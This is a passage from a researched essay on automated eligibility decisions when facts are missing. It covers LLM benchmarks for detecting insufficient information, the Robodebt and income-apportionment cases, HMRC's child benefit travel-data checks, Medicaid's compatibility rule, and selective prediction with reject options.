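In the published examples, models both answer without enough information and decline to answer when they have enough. Gemini 3 Pro had to decide whether a man's pancreatitis was severe, which requires at least three points out of eight. The notes covered four items, all scoring zero, and left out the other four, so his total could be anything from 0 to 4. The model listed the missing items, reasoned that he would need abnormal results on three of them, and concluded that the case was not severe. GPT-5.2 declined to say whether a newborn's score was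 normal because one item was missing. The newborn already had the seven points needed, and no result could have lowered the score.

Step-by-step reasoning let Watanabe and colleagues see where each answer went wrong. Of 125 errors, 102 came from assuming plausible values for missing items, and 18 from treating incompleteness itself as decisive. The researchers suggest that training a model to predict likely text may bias it towards assuming likely values.

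Telling the models to be careful had mixed results. When a prompt warned that the user would go to prison if the answer was wrong, Llama 4 Maverick's score on open cases rose from 64% to 86%, but its score on settled cases fell from 81% to 62%. Watanabe and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation between the two scores (−0.45) and describe the trade-off as inevitable. But in their own figures, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 43% to 67% on open cases and stayed at 100% on settled ones. Each model answered only 21 to 32 cases of each kind, so small differences mean little. Asking the models to check their own answers did not help.

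### When a fuller file looks sufficient

*ClinDet-Bench* shares a weakness with the Colorado test. Removing facts makes a case more likely to be open but also makes it shorter on information, so a model could do fairly well just by responding based on how much information it is given. GPT 5.2's Colorado results are consistent with this. With the basic prompt, it left open 70% of cases with four missing facts but only 30% of incomplete cases overall.

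In *When to Stop Asking*, Watanabe and colleagues tested whether a model could tell a settled medical case from an open one when both had the same number of missing items. They built 120 pairs of cases and had the model pick the settled case in each. They then added a relevant fact or some irrelevant text to one case without changing whether it was settled. Each pair had nine versions, for a total of 1,080 pairs.

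One pair is the two patients from the CHADS₂ example. The open case is the patient with high blood pressure whose notes omit age and stroke history. If the notes also say that this patient is 68, four of the five items are known, but the case is still open because a past stroke would raise the total from 1 to 3 and the threshold is 2.

The table gives the share of pairs in which the model chose the wrong case. Guessing would give 50%.

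| Model | Reasoning | Nothing added | Relevant fact added to settled case | Relevant fact added to open case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none | 34.2% | 23.3% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | maximum | 1.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | none | 42.5% | 35.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | high | 12.5% | 4.2% | 23.3% |

Watanabe and colleagues call this factor coverage bias. A model tends to treat the amount of relevant information as a sign that it has enough. All five models they tested made more mistakes when the open case included an additional relevant fact, with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, irrelevant text had the opposite effect, making a case look less settled. Reasoning removed much of that effect.

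Reasoning cut GPT-5.5's error rate on the original pairs from 34.2% to 1.7%. With so few errors, the remaining bias is hard to measure. The increase from 1.7% to 5.0% is four pairs out of 120, and the confidence interval for the bias includes zero. Opus 4.5 still showed a clear bias at its highest reasoning setting.

An agency might see the same error when a claimant sends payslips, bank statements and a tenancy agreement but not the document the decision depends on. This is a guess, because the medical cases were only a few lines long and the models compared them two at a time. The prompt also named the scoring system without listing its items or threshold, whereas an agency can give the model the rule.

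### Earlier benchmarks and newer models

AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, is one of the two benchmarks usually used for this problem, both from 2025. It combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) sorts the unanswerable ones into six types. Some omit a premise, which is the closest match to an incomplete application. Others rest on a false premise, have several readings, ask for an opinion, concern something nobody knows, or have an answer that has changed since the model's training. A single score across all six types is a poor measure of how well a model notices missing facts. Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining and, as Lou and Shin report, that training models to reason made them worse at it by 24% on average.

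This result does not necessarily contradict the medical one, because the experiments changed different things. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the effect of training a model to reason, while Watanabe and colleagues let already trained models reason for longer. The medical test also made the model choose between two cases, so a general reluctance to say "I don't know" could not affect the score. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that the damage depends on how the training rewards reasoning.

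QuestBench, by Li, Kim and Wang (2025), gives models problems that each lack exactly one necessary value and tests whether they can pick the question that would supply it. Afane and colleagues cite its main result, which is that models able to solve the complete versions of the logic and maths problems chose the right question only 40% to 50% of the time.

Newer models do better on some tests. *PSEBench* (2026) tests models on reports of patient safety incidents, including 1,362 with missing facts. The Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models mostly asked one question per case, which suits a case with one gap. Several smaller or older models often asked nothing, and models built for medicine almost never asked. The small Llama-3.1-8B asked four or more questions in most cases but found few of the missing facts.

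Language models still struggle to notice gaps in legal questions. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026) uses 58 legal queries and 144 incomplete versions of them, which practising attorneys annotated. The median recall of ten frontier models was 0.44, so a typical model found fewer than half of the missing elements. Models either hedged indiscriminately or based their answers on invented assumptions, and none handled both complete and incomplete queries well. *LexPilot* (2026) gave three models laypeople's questions about Chinese civil cases, with essential details missing from the questions. The models told the user about the gap in only 4.2% to 7.3% of cases and predicted a verdict outright in 34.4% to 41.3%.

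Recent models can also give different answers to the same question. In an example from *UtilityBench* (2026), two named women approach a man in a bar, and the model is asked which of them was a prostitute. The text gives no evidence that either was. GPT-5.6 Sol chose one of the women, while Gemini 3.6 Flash said it could not tell.

### Letting the model read and code decide

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, reports much better results from a test that made clear exactly which facts mattered. The test used 1,200 invented emergency cases and six medical calculators. Claude Opus 5.5, working as an agent, could read the notes, question a simulated doctor and run the calculator. It put 99.6% of patients in the right category and answered too early in only 0.2% of cases, but 9.5% of its questions could not have changed the result.

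Vera Zúñiga compared this agent with a system that divides the work between a language model and ordinary code. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the notes and marks each input as present, absent or unknown, with an exact quotation as evidence. If the quotation does not appear in the notes, the code changes the input to unknown. The code then calculates the range of possible scores and asks only about facts that could change the category. This system was 99.4% accurate and never asked an irrelevant question or answered too early.

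The two systems differed more when the simulated doctor sometimes gave wrong answers or did not know the answer. The agent's accuracy fell to 83.5% and the divided system's to 87.0%, and the agent answered too early in 2.7% of cases. But on messy notes with a reliable doctor, the agent did slightly better (99.8% against 98.6%), because the divided system's smaller model misread some of the notes.

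In a third version, the code treated every unmentioned finding as normal. It placed 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category even when the doctor answered perfectly.

For the rent supplement, the divided system would have a language model find the details of the applicant's income and children in her letter, and a rules engine decide whether she qualifies. The rules engine can only apply rules precise enough to write as code, so it could not decide whether a worker had "good cause" to quit. Imprecise rules may also explain why models do so much worse on legal queries. In Vera Zúñiga's test, the agent started with a list of the facts it needed, but on a legal query the model has to work out that list from the law before it can notice what is missing.

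### Benchmarks that reward guessing

A test can only measure whether a model notices missing information if its answer key correctly identifies what is missing. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public benchmarks in which systems apply written rules to cases. Among other faults, they found answers in the keys that the information shown to the model does not support.

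One question in the LegalBench benchmark is whether a woman with a taxable income of $97,407 owes $24,056 in tax. The full statute supports the answer key's "yes", but the extract shown to the model leaves out the tax rates. A model would therefore lose the mark for pointing out the omission and gain it for guessing "yes". Another benchmark, RuleArena Tax, uses zero for a missing tax schedule, even after Xiao and Cai corrected other parts of its answers.

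Medicine has the same problem. Vera Zúñiga notes that MedCalc-Bench, the standard test for medical calculations, treats anything a note doesn't mention as absent or normal. In a sample of 584 of its case reports, only 52% contained enough information to determine the patient's category. A model that does well on such a test may have learned to assume that anything unmentioned is absent or normal, which is the habit an agency most needs to avoid.

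ShARC, a dataset from 2018, is closer to benefit decisions. It gives the model a rule, a question, the user's situation and any earlier conversation. *SemTree* (2026), which still uses it, lists the four possible responses as yes, no, irrelevant and "more", which means that the system should ask a follow-up question. Xiao and Cai found two records that give the model identical input. In both, a person in Minnesota who plans to study nursing asks, "Do I qualify for this benefit program?" The programme requires Native American status, among other things, and the person has not mentioned it. The correct answer in one record is to ask about that status, but in the other it is "No", because a hidden field says that the person is not Native American.

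No model can match both answers, because it has no access to the hidden field. Xiao and Cai do not choose between them. On the visible facts, though, refusing the application for lack of that status would be premature, and asking the follow-up question is better.

The fault is rare in ShARC. Xiao and Cai found five affected records, all in the training and development sets and none among the 8,276 test records. They searched only for identical wording, so they would have missed two versions of the same case phrased differently.

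## Filling gaps from other records or by estimation

When a missing fact could change the outcome, an agency may be able to get it from another department's records or estimate it instead of asking the applicant. Either approach saves the applicant work, but it also lets the agency act on information the applicant has never seen. Australia and the UK both harmed large numbers of people this way.

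### Retrieval, inference and absent records

Suppose the rent supplement applicant has not sent her payslip for March, and the city can search the tax office's wage data. If the data show that she earned 1,380 in March, the city has retrieved the missing figure. If they show only that she earned 16,560 over the year, the city can divide by twelve and infer the same 1,380, but she may have earned nothing in some months and 2,000 in others. If the data contain no wages for her at all, the city might treat the missing record as evidence that she had no income.

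Before relying on a retrieved income figure, the city has to know that the record belongs to the applicant, covers March and is up to date. If it estimates her March pay by dividing a yearly total, it also needs a reason to think her pay was steady. A missing record is evidence that she earned nothing only if her earnings would have been recorded. Payroll data, for example, does not include a self-employed cleaner's earnings.

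### When estimates mislead

Whether imputation misleads depends on why the data are missing. Let Y be the missing value, such as income, let X be the facts the agency has, and let R = 1 mean that the applicant left Y blank. Statisticians distinguish three situations:

- Data are missing completely at random if P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1). For example, a faulty scanner loses every fiftieth page.
- Data are missing at random if P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). Younger applicants might skip the income question more often, as long as high and low earners of the same age skip it equally often.
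- Data are missing not at random if the chance of a blank still depends on Y among people with the same X.

Estimates based on the applicants who answered can be right on average when data are missing at random, because those applicants are a fair guide to similar ones who did not answer. If data are missing not at random, the estimates will usually be biased. Suppose 100 applicants have similar records, but 80 earn 1,200 a month and 20 earn 1,800, which is over the limit of 1,500. Eight of the low earners and ten of the high earners leave the income box empty, perhaps because high earners suspect that the answer will count against them. Those who answered earn 1,273 on average, so if the city fills the blanks with that figure, it pays all 18 who did not answer. Those 18 actually earn 1,533 on average, and ten of them are over the limit.

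The city can't discover this from the forms alone, because it would need the missing incomes. It could ask a random sample of the people who left the income box empty to provide payslips.

An estimate that is correct on average can still be wrong for every person in the group. If half of a group earn 1,200 and half earn 1,800, the average is 1,500, which nobody earns. The supplement requires an income below 1,500, so a city that used the average to fill in missing incomes would refuse the whole group, including the half who qualify.

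### Robodebt's arithmetic

From 2015 to 2019, Australia ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. Benefit rates depended on a person's income in each fortnight, which recipients reported to Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits. The tax office had income totals from employers, often for a whole year. The scheme divided each total evenly between the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual fortnightly income, much as Michigan's unemployment system spread earnings over time.

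Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of a year, loses the job, and spends the other 13 on benefit with no earnings. Averaging assigns $1,000 of income to every fortnight. In this invented example, the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $200.

| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 (working) | Fortnights 14–26 (on benefit) |
|---|---|---|
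| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none | $600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | $200 |
| False debt | none | $400 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to $5,200, and the scheme's 10% penalty would raise it to $5,720. Yet the tax record and the person's reports of no earnings are both correct. They conflict only because the scheme assumed that the person earned the same amount every fortnight.

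Under the test for determinable cases, the yearly total is not enough to determine the debt. The person could have earned nothing while on benefit and owe nothing, or could have earned at least $1,400 in every benefit fortnight and owe the whole $7,800. Averaging produces one figure from that range with no evidence that it is the right one.

Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Someone on benefit all year who earns $2,600 and reports none of it averages $100 a fortnight, too little to reduce the benefit. If she earned the money in just two fortnights, $1,300 in each, Centrelink overpaid her by $1,100.

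For people on benefit for only part of the year, though, the error tends to disadvantage them. They usually claim because their earnings have fallen, so they usually earn less in their fortnights on benefit than their average for the year. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher, analysed government data for the royal commission, the public inquiry into the scheme. According to ANU Reporter, almost nobody with earnings had completely stable ones, and many people received benefits for only part of a year. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Whiteford adds that averaging suits students especially badly because the tax and academic years don't coincide.

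### What happened when people did not reply

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a ruling on a class action by recipients, describes the procedure:

1. The system compared averaged tax data with the income that the person had reported.
2. If this suggested an overpayment, the system sent a letter telling the person to confirm or update the income by a deadline.
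3. If the person sent nothing, or too little to explain the difference, the system assumed that the averaged figures were correct.
4. It recalculated the benefit and sent a debt notice.
5. If the person did not pay, the government could take the money from tax refunds or bank accounts, or sue.

The default outcome was therefore a debt. According to the royal commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), only about 40% of people made contact in pilots in 2015, so officials had reason to expect this outcome to be common. Some letters went to people who had left the benefit system years earlier and had since moved. The scheme went back about five years, but the agency's website had told recipients to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. Staff also left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people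 respond online.

Replying could also lead to a debt. Some people confirmed the yearly figure because it was correct, and nobody had warned them that the system would then average it. By late January 2017, 76% of the people in the online version of the scheme, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging.

Centrelink's parent department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt, but it treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to give details. Robodebt made the recipient do that work, often for periods whose records the department was better placed to get. The original Robodebt plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments over three tax years.

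### Robodebt's legal defect and its aftermath

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The Federal Court declared that a debt decision was invalid if it relied solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person was likely to have earned the same amount each fortnight. The declaration does not rule out averaging for someone on a steady salary if the agency has evidence of the salary. In an earlier test case in 2019, the judge found "no probative material" for the assumption of equal earnings, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*.

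The government had plenty of warning about averaging. Its own lawyers had raised doubts in 2014, and a tribunal had rejected the method in about 29 decisions by the end of May 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six people referred to it by the royal commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled another department's officials while they were preparing the cabinet proposal, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman during an investigation of the scheme. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

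The government has refunded or promised to refund the money it collected, and in 2022 it paid about $112 million in a first settlement. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments based on individual assessments should begin in mid-2028. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The original proposal forecast that the whole budget package would save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt.

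### Payslips that cover two benefit periods

Australia used another estimate for much longer, from the early 1990s to 2020. Centrelink often had a recipient's payslips but not the days worked, and pay periods did not match benefit fortnights. It therefore spread the income on each payslip over the pay period, a method it called income apportionment.

Matthew Chaplin, who received a youth benefit, worked irregular shifts at a grocery store. The store's pay week ran from Monday to Sunday, while the benefit fortnight began on a Thursday. Suppose a payslip shows $280 for a week in which a new fortnight began. Spreading that evenly over seven days puts $120 in the old fortnight and $160 in the new one. But if Chaplin worked only on the weekend, all $280 belongs in the new one.

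More than 5.3 million debts relied on apportionment, according to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025). The government's own sampling found that it had overcharged 64% of the people it billed and undercharged 29%. Payslips are much better evidence than yearly tax totals, but Centrelink still could not tell from them when people had earned the money.

The Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* says that estimating spared recipients unreasonable paperwork and rested on a genuine misreading of the law. Reporting every shift would have been tedious, and the median debt was only $330, but estimating produced debts of the wrong size.

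In *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), the High Court of Australia found a way to decide such cases without an estimate. For periods before 7 December 2020, if the decision-maker knows when someone received pay but cannot establish when they earned it, the pay counts in the fortnight in which they received it. The whole $280 then goes into one fortnight. Chaplin may have done the work in a different fortnight, but both sides can check the date of payment.

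An Act of December 2025 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) had already validated past decisions that would have been invalid only because they used apportionment. People can apply for up to $600 for each affected debt under a scheme described in the Department of Social Services' *Public statement income apportionment following High Court decision*.

### Missing return journeys in the UK

The British government made a different mistake with child benefit, which goes to about 6.9 million families and generally requires the claimant to live in the UK. Parents who emigrate often forget to tell HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays the benefit. HMRC began using Home Office travel data to look for claimants who had flown out and had no recorded return within 12 weeks.

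How strongly a missing return record suggests that a claimant has emigrated depends on how often people return without being recorded. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 claimants who fly abroad have emigrated, and none of the 20 has a return record. If 2% of the other 980 also lack one, about half of the claimants without a return record still live in the UK. If only 0.1% of the 980 lack one, about 95% of the claimants without a return record have emigrated.

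The travel data had many gaps of this kind. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that the data came mainly from details that airlines collect before departure, so they included people who cancelled their trips. The data did not cover ferries or trains, so someone who flew to France and came back through the Channel Tunnel seemed never to have returned. Residents of Northern Ireland often fly home through Ireland and cross the land border, which also leaves no record. The Home Office had told HMRC that the data could not establish residence on their own.

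In a pilot in 2024, experienced staff therefore checked payroll records for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK. This removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. The search also covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. As a result, HMRC could question a claim for a child born after the supposed absence.

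HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October 2025 and suspended each payment immediately, before the claimant could reply. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, made these decisions, but the staff worked without the check that had protected many eligible claimants in the pilot.

HMRC's letters made it harder for claimants to get their money back. The pilot form had 14 questions on five pages, but in the rollout, people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received a form with 73 questions on 14 pages that HMRC had not tested. HMRC asked them for return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a summary from the family doctor, though a parent who had cancelled the trip would have no return ticket to send.

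### How many claimants were eligible

The National Audit Office compared the results of the pilot and the rollout as they stood in April 2026:

| Result | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
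| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The payroll check figure is 13% here and 12% above because the table leaves out a few matches that HMRC had removed for other reasons. Of the claimants in the rollout, 59% were either found eligible or removed because of payroll records. The National Audit Office's press summary says that HMRC suspended payments to "over 8000" eligible claimants, but this omits the 5,327 whom a simpler payroll check later cleared. When HMRC stopped those people's payments, it already held evidence that they were working in the UK.

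None of these shares precisely measures how many claimants had emigrated. HMRC let people confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, and the simpler payroll check resolved doubts in claimants' favour, so some ineligible people may have kept the benefit. But HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply to its letter, so the 38% may include some UK residents.

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year. It had used the pilot to project savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for each pound spent. That return counts only HMRC's spending, so it leaves out the weeks eligible families went without the benefit and the work of proving they were eligible. By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation.

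HMRC restarted the search in March 2026 with better data and more time for claimants to respond. The travel data now include ferries and trains, and staff check payroll records before they write to anyone. HMRC has also excluded Northern Ireland residents travelling to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the absence. Claimants have a month to answer before HMRC suspends payment, and another month before it makes a final decision. The first form has 15 questions and asks only for tickets and bank statements. HMRC began with 50 new enquiries a week and raised the number to 100 in April, compared with as many as 5,200 a week the previous October.

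### The US rule on compatible records

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, limits when a state may ask applicants for more information. Under *Use of information and requests of additional information from individuals* (42 CFR 435.952), if an applicant's statement and the electronic data are "reasonably compatible", the state must base its decision on that information. It may ask for more only if it cannot get the information electronically or if the statement and the data are not compatible.

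Two income figures are compatible if both are above the limit, or if both are at or below it. The size of the difference does not matter. With an invented limit of 1,500 a month, the rule works like this:

| Applicant states | Electronic data show | Difference | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,450 | 450 | Accepts that income is within the limit |
| 1,480 | 1,520 | 40 | Asks the applicant about the difference |
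| 1,900 | 2,600 | 700 | Finds that income is over the limit |

The rule makes the earlier test for conflicting figures a legal duty. When the figures are incompatible, the state must seek more information and allow a reasonable time for the reply. An explanation can be enough, such as that the data include a job the applicant has since left. The state may demand documents only when electronic data are unavailable and setting up a data match would not be effective. It may not refuse, end or reduce coverage because of matched data until it has sought more information and given notice and hearing rights. Under a rule like this, HMRC would have had to write to families before stopping their money.

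Robodebt sent letters before it raised debts, so asking first would not have been enough to prevent it. A system also has to compare figures that measure the same thing. A person can earn nothing in one fortnight and $26,000 over the year, but a system that divides the yearly figure by 26 creates a false conflict with the fortnightly earnings. The Medicaid rule asks fewer people for proof, but it accepts some mistaken grants because two compatible figures can both be wrong.

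### Retrieval as relief from paperwork

That trade can help applicants a great deal. Suppose 1,000 eligible people apply without a payslip and half of them would send one if asked. A city that asks them all will lose 500 eligible people. If wage records settle 700 of the cases and the city asks only the other 300, it will lose 150, assuming half of them also reply. The gain goes to the people who would have struggled most with the request.

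Some applicants have neither a usable record nor a document. The Medicaid rule requires states to accept a person's own word, case by case, when documents do not exist or are not reasonably available, for example because of homelessness, domestic violence or a natural disaster. The exceptions include citizenship and immigration status, for which the law specifically requires documents.

HMRC also defended data matching as a way to reduce paperwork, since the alternative was for every family to reconfirm its eligibility regularly. The first rollout affected about one family in 290, so it required far fewer people to fill in forms than general reconfirmation would have. But those families' payments stopped while they did so. The redesigned process still contacts only people whose records raise doubts, and most of those who are eligible should now be able to respond before any payment stops.

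## When a prediction is too uncertain to act on

Sometimes no record supplies the missing fact, but the agency holds thousands of past applications that resemble the new one. A statistical model can use them to estimate the probability p that the applicant is eligible. In selective prediction, the system decides a case only when p is close enough to 1 or 0, and otherwise abstains. The test for determinable cases ignored probabilities, so even a case with a 98% chance of eligibility did not pass it. Selective prediction allows some premature decisions and is meant to limit the harm they do.

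### The action with the lowest expected cost

Most of this work starts from a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for a yes-or-no question, where p is the estimated probability that the answer is yes. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake in either direction and c for abstaining, the system answers yes when p is above 1 − c, answers no when p is below c, and otherwise abstains. With c = 0.2, it answers only when p is above 0.8 or below 0.2. The system doesn't need to distinguish a p of 0.88 from a p of 0.96, because it answers yes in both cases.

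In a benefit system the two mistakes rarely cost the same. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general version: find the answer with the lowest expected cost, then compare that cost with the cost of abstaining. Suppose the city puts the cost of wrongly refusing the rent supplement at 10, of wrongly granting it at 4, and of referring the case to an official at 1. For an applicant whose chance of being eligible is p:

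- granting has an expected cost of 4(1 − p);
- refusing has an expected cost of 10p;
- referring costs 1.

The system grants when p ≥ 0.75, because the expected loss from granting, 4(1 − p), is then no greater than the loss of 1 from referring. It refuses when p ≤ 0.10, because the expected loss from refusing, 10p, is then also no greater than 1. It refers everyone in between.

Let p be the probability that an applicant is eligible, and let R, G and d be the losses from a wrongful refusal, a wrongful grant and a referral. The system grants the application if p ≥ 1 − d/G, refuses it if p ≤ d/R, and refers it if p falls in between. A larger R lowers the refusal threshold, a larger G raises the grant threshold, and a larger d brings the two thresholds closer together, so fewer cases are referred.

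| Wrongful refusal | Wrongful grant | Referral | Refuse at or below | Grant at or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If a referral carries a loss of 3, it never has the lowest expected loss of the available actions. The system then decides every case itself, and grants when p is at least 4/(10 + 4), or about 0.29.

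Some systems measure uncertainty without using these costs. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), a legal analysis of such systems, uses entropy, which is highest at p = 0.5 and falls equally on either side. A cutoff on entropy therefore treats applicants at 0.2 and 0.8 alike, although under the first row of costs the city should refer the applicant at 0.2 and pay the one at 0.8.

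### Who should set the costs

A model can't learn these costs from past applications, because they are judgements about how much each kind of harm matters. If nobody makes these judgements, the software usually has one built in. Many programs answer yes whenever p is at least 0.5. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) calls this a convention, which is well motivated if the two mistakes do equal harm and the model is correctly specified. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that developers who maximise accuracy also assume equal harm. With a cutoff of 0.5, the city would refuse an applicant at p = 0.4. Refusing her has an expected cost of 4, compared with 2.4 for paying her and 1 for referring her.

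The agency has an interest in how these costs are set, because it pays for referrals while the applicant bears most of the harm from a wrongful refusal. If a short-staffed agency raised the cost assigned to a referral from 1 to 2, its software would start refusing applicants whose estimated probability of eligibility was between 0.10 and 0.20, even though the eligibility rules had not changed. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of a related abuse called strategic abstention, in which an institution uses uncertainty to justify deferring people it would rather not serve.

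For these reasons the legislature, or a minister who answers to it, should set and publish the weight given to each kind of error. The weights need not be exact. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, chose in advance seven ratios between the weights of its two errors, from 0.1 to 9. As the ratio rises across that range, the threshold for its two-way choice falls from 0.91 to 0.10. An agency could likewise publish its results for several ratios, so that people can see which applicants the choice of ratio affects.

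### Coverage, error and calibration

Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides on its own. Selective risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong. Suppose the city receives 1,000 applications and the model gives each application one of four scores.

| p | Applicants | Eligible | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 380 | Grant |
| 0.80 | 200 | 160 | Grant |
| 0.50 | 200 | 100 | Refer |
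| 0.05 | 200 | 10 | Refuse |

The system decides 800 cases, so its coverage is 80%. It wrongly pays 60 people and wrongly refuses 10, an error of 8.8% among decided cases. Other policies give other combinations:

| Whom the city refers | Coverage | Error among decided cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 17% | 740 |
| Applicants at 0.50 | 80% | 8.8% | 540 |
| Applicants at 0.50 and 0.80 | 60% | 5% | 580 |
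| Everyone | 0% | none decided | 1,000 |

The risk–coverage curve plots the system's error rate against its coverage, the share of cases it decides without referral. A vendor can advertise a low error rate by having the system decide only easy cases, so an agency should ask for the whole curve. Accepting more than the minimum error rate would be cheaper here, because the extra referrals needed to reach that minimum cost more than the mistakes they prevent.

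These calculations work only if the model is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the applicants it scores at 0.80 are eligible. A model can be calibrated overall and still give inaccurate scores for part of the group. The 200 applicants at 0.80 might be 100 employees, of whom 90 are eligible, and 100 self-employed people, of whom 70 are. The self-employed applicants' chance of being eligible is 0.70, so the city should refer them, but it pays them because the model scores them at 0.80. Sargeant and colleagues note that developers rarely check calibration for the whole population, let alone within groups. An agency also can't treat a language model's confident tone as a high p, since such models often decide incomplete cases without indicating any uncertainty.

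Refusals are harder to check than approvals because a city can audit the people it pays but seldom learns whether someone it refused was eligible. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses filling in the unseen outcomes with another model's predictions, but errors in those predictions can distort the measured differences between groups. A city could avoid relying on those predictions by having officials fully investigate a random sample of the applicants its system would refuse.

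### Officials make mistakes too

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each referral and assumes that the referral produces the right answer. Learning to defer, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces to Madras and colleagues, adds a penalty for the official's mistakes. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the penalty for consulting an expert is a fee plus a penalty for that expert's errors, and the system learns to send each case to the expert with the lowest total.

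Suppose the city's officials wrongly refuse 10% of eligible applicants and wrongly pay 10% of ineligible ones. A referral now costs

1 + 10 × 0.1p + 4 × 0.1(1 − p) = 1.4 + 0.6p.

Setting this cost equal to the cost of granting moves the upper threshold to about 0.57, and setting it equal to the cost of refusing moves the lower one to about 0.15. The system refers fewer people because officials settle fewer cases correctly. An applicant at 0.60, whom the city would have referred before, now gets paid.

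Error rates also differ between kinds of case. If officials interpret self-employed people's accounts well but the model does not, the system should refer more of those applicants to officials. Finding these differences requires past cases that record both the official's decision and the correct answer, but agency files usually contain only the decision. If an agency trains the system on those decisions as if they were correct, its officials will appear to make no errors.

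*Better Together?* (2025) describes one of the first randomised trials of people working with an algorithm in child protection, in which the workers and the algorithm each corrected some of the other's mistakes. The algorithm reduced workers' tendency to investigate Black children, particularly those it scored as low risk. The workers prevented some investigations of Hispanic children that the algorithm would have caused. An average error rate for officials would hide both effects, and that rate can change with their workload and how readily they accept a machine's suggestion.

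### Guarantees that fail for a particular gap

Conformal prediction puts a range around an estimate and guarantees how often such ranges contain the true value. Suppose the city's model estimates monthly income. The city tests it on 1,000 past applicants left out of the training data and finds that 90% of the estimates were within 200 of the true figure. For a new applicant with an estimate of 1,250, the system gives a range of 1,050 to 1,450, entirely below the limit of 1,500. For an estimate of 1,380, the range is 1,180 to 1,580, which crosses the limit, so the system should abstain.

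At least 90% of these ranges will contain the true income, even if the model is poor, as long as they include a small correction for the limited number of past cases. A poor model produces wide ranges. The guarantee requires new applicants to resemble past ones, so it can fail when the city changes its form or economic conditions change.

Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) proved in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* that the guarantee still holds when a system fills in missing inputs with estimates, whatever the reason they are missing. But it holds only on average across all applicants. If 900 applicants send complete files and their ranges are right 94% of the time, the ranges for the 100 without a payslip can be right only 54% of the time and the average will still be 90%. In their simulation with three inputs, the ranges were right far less often than the target when the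 most informative input was missing, and even less often when another was missing as well.

The reason is that a missing input makes the outcome harder to predict, while the system widens everybody's range by the same correction. For a simple linear model with normally distributed data, the narrowest valid 90% range has a width of

2 × 1.64 × √(V + σ²),

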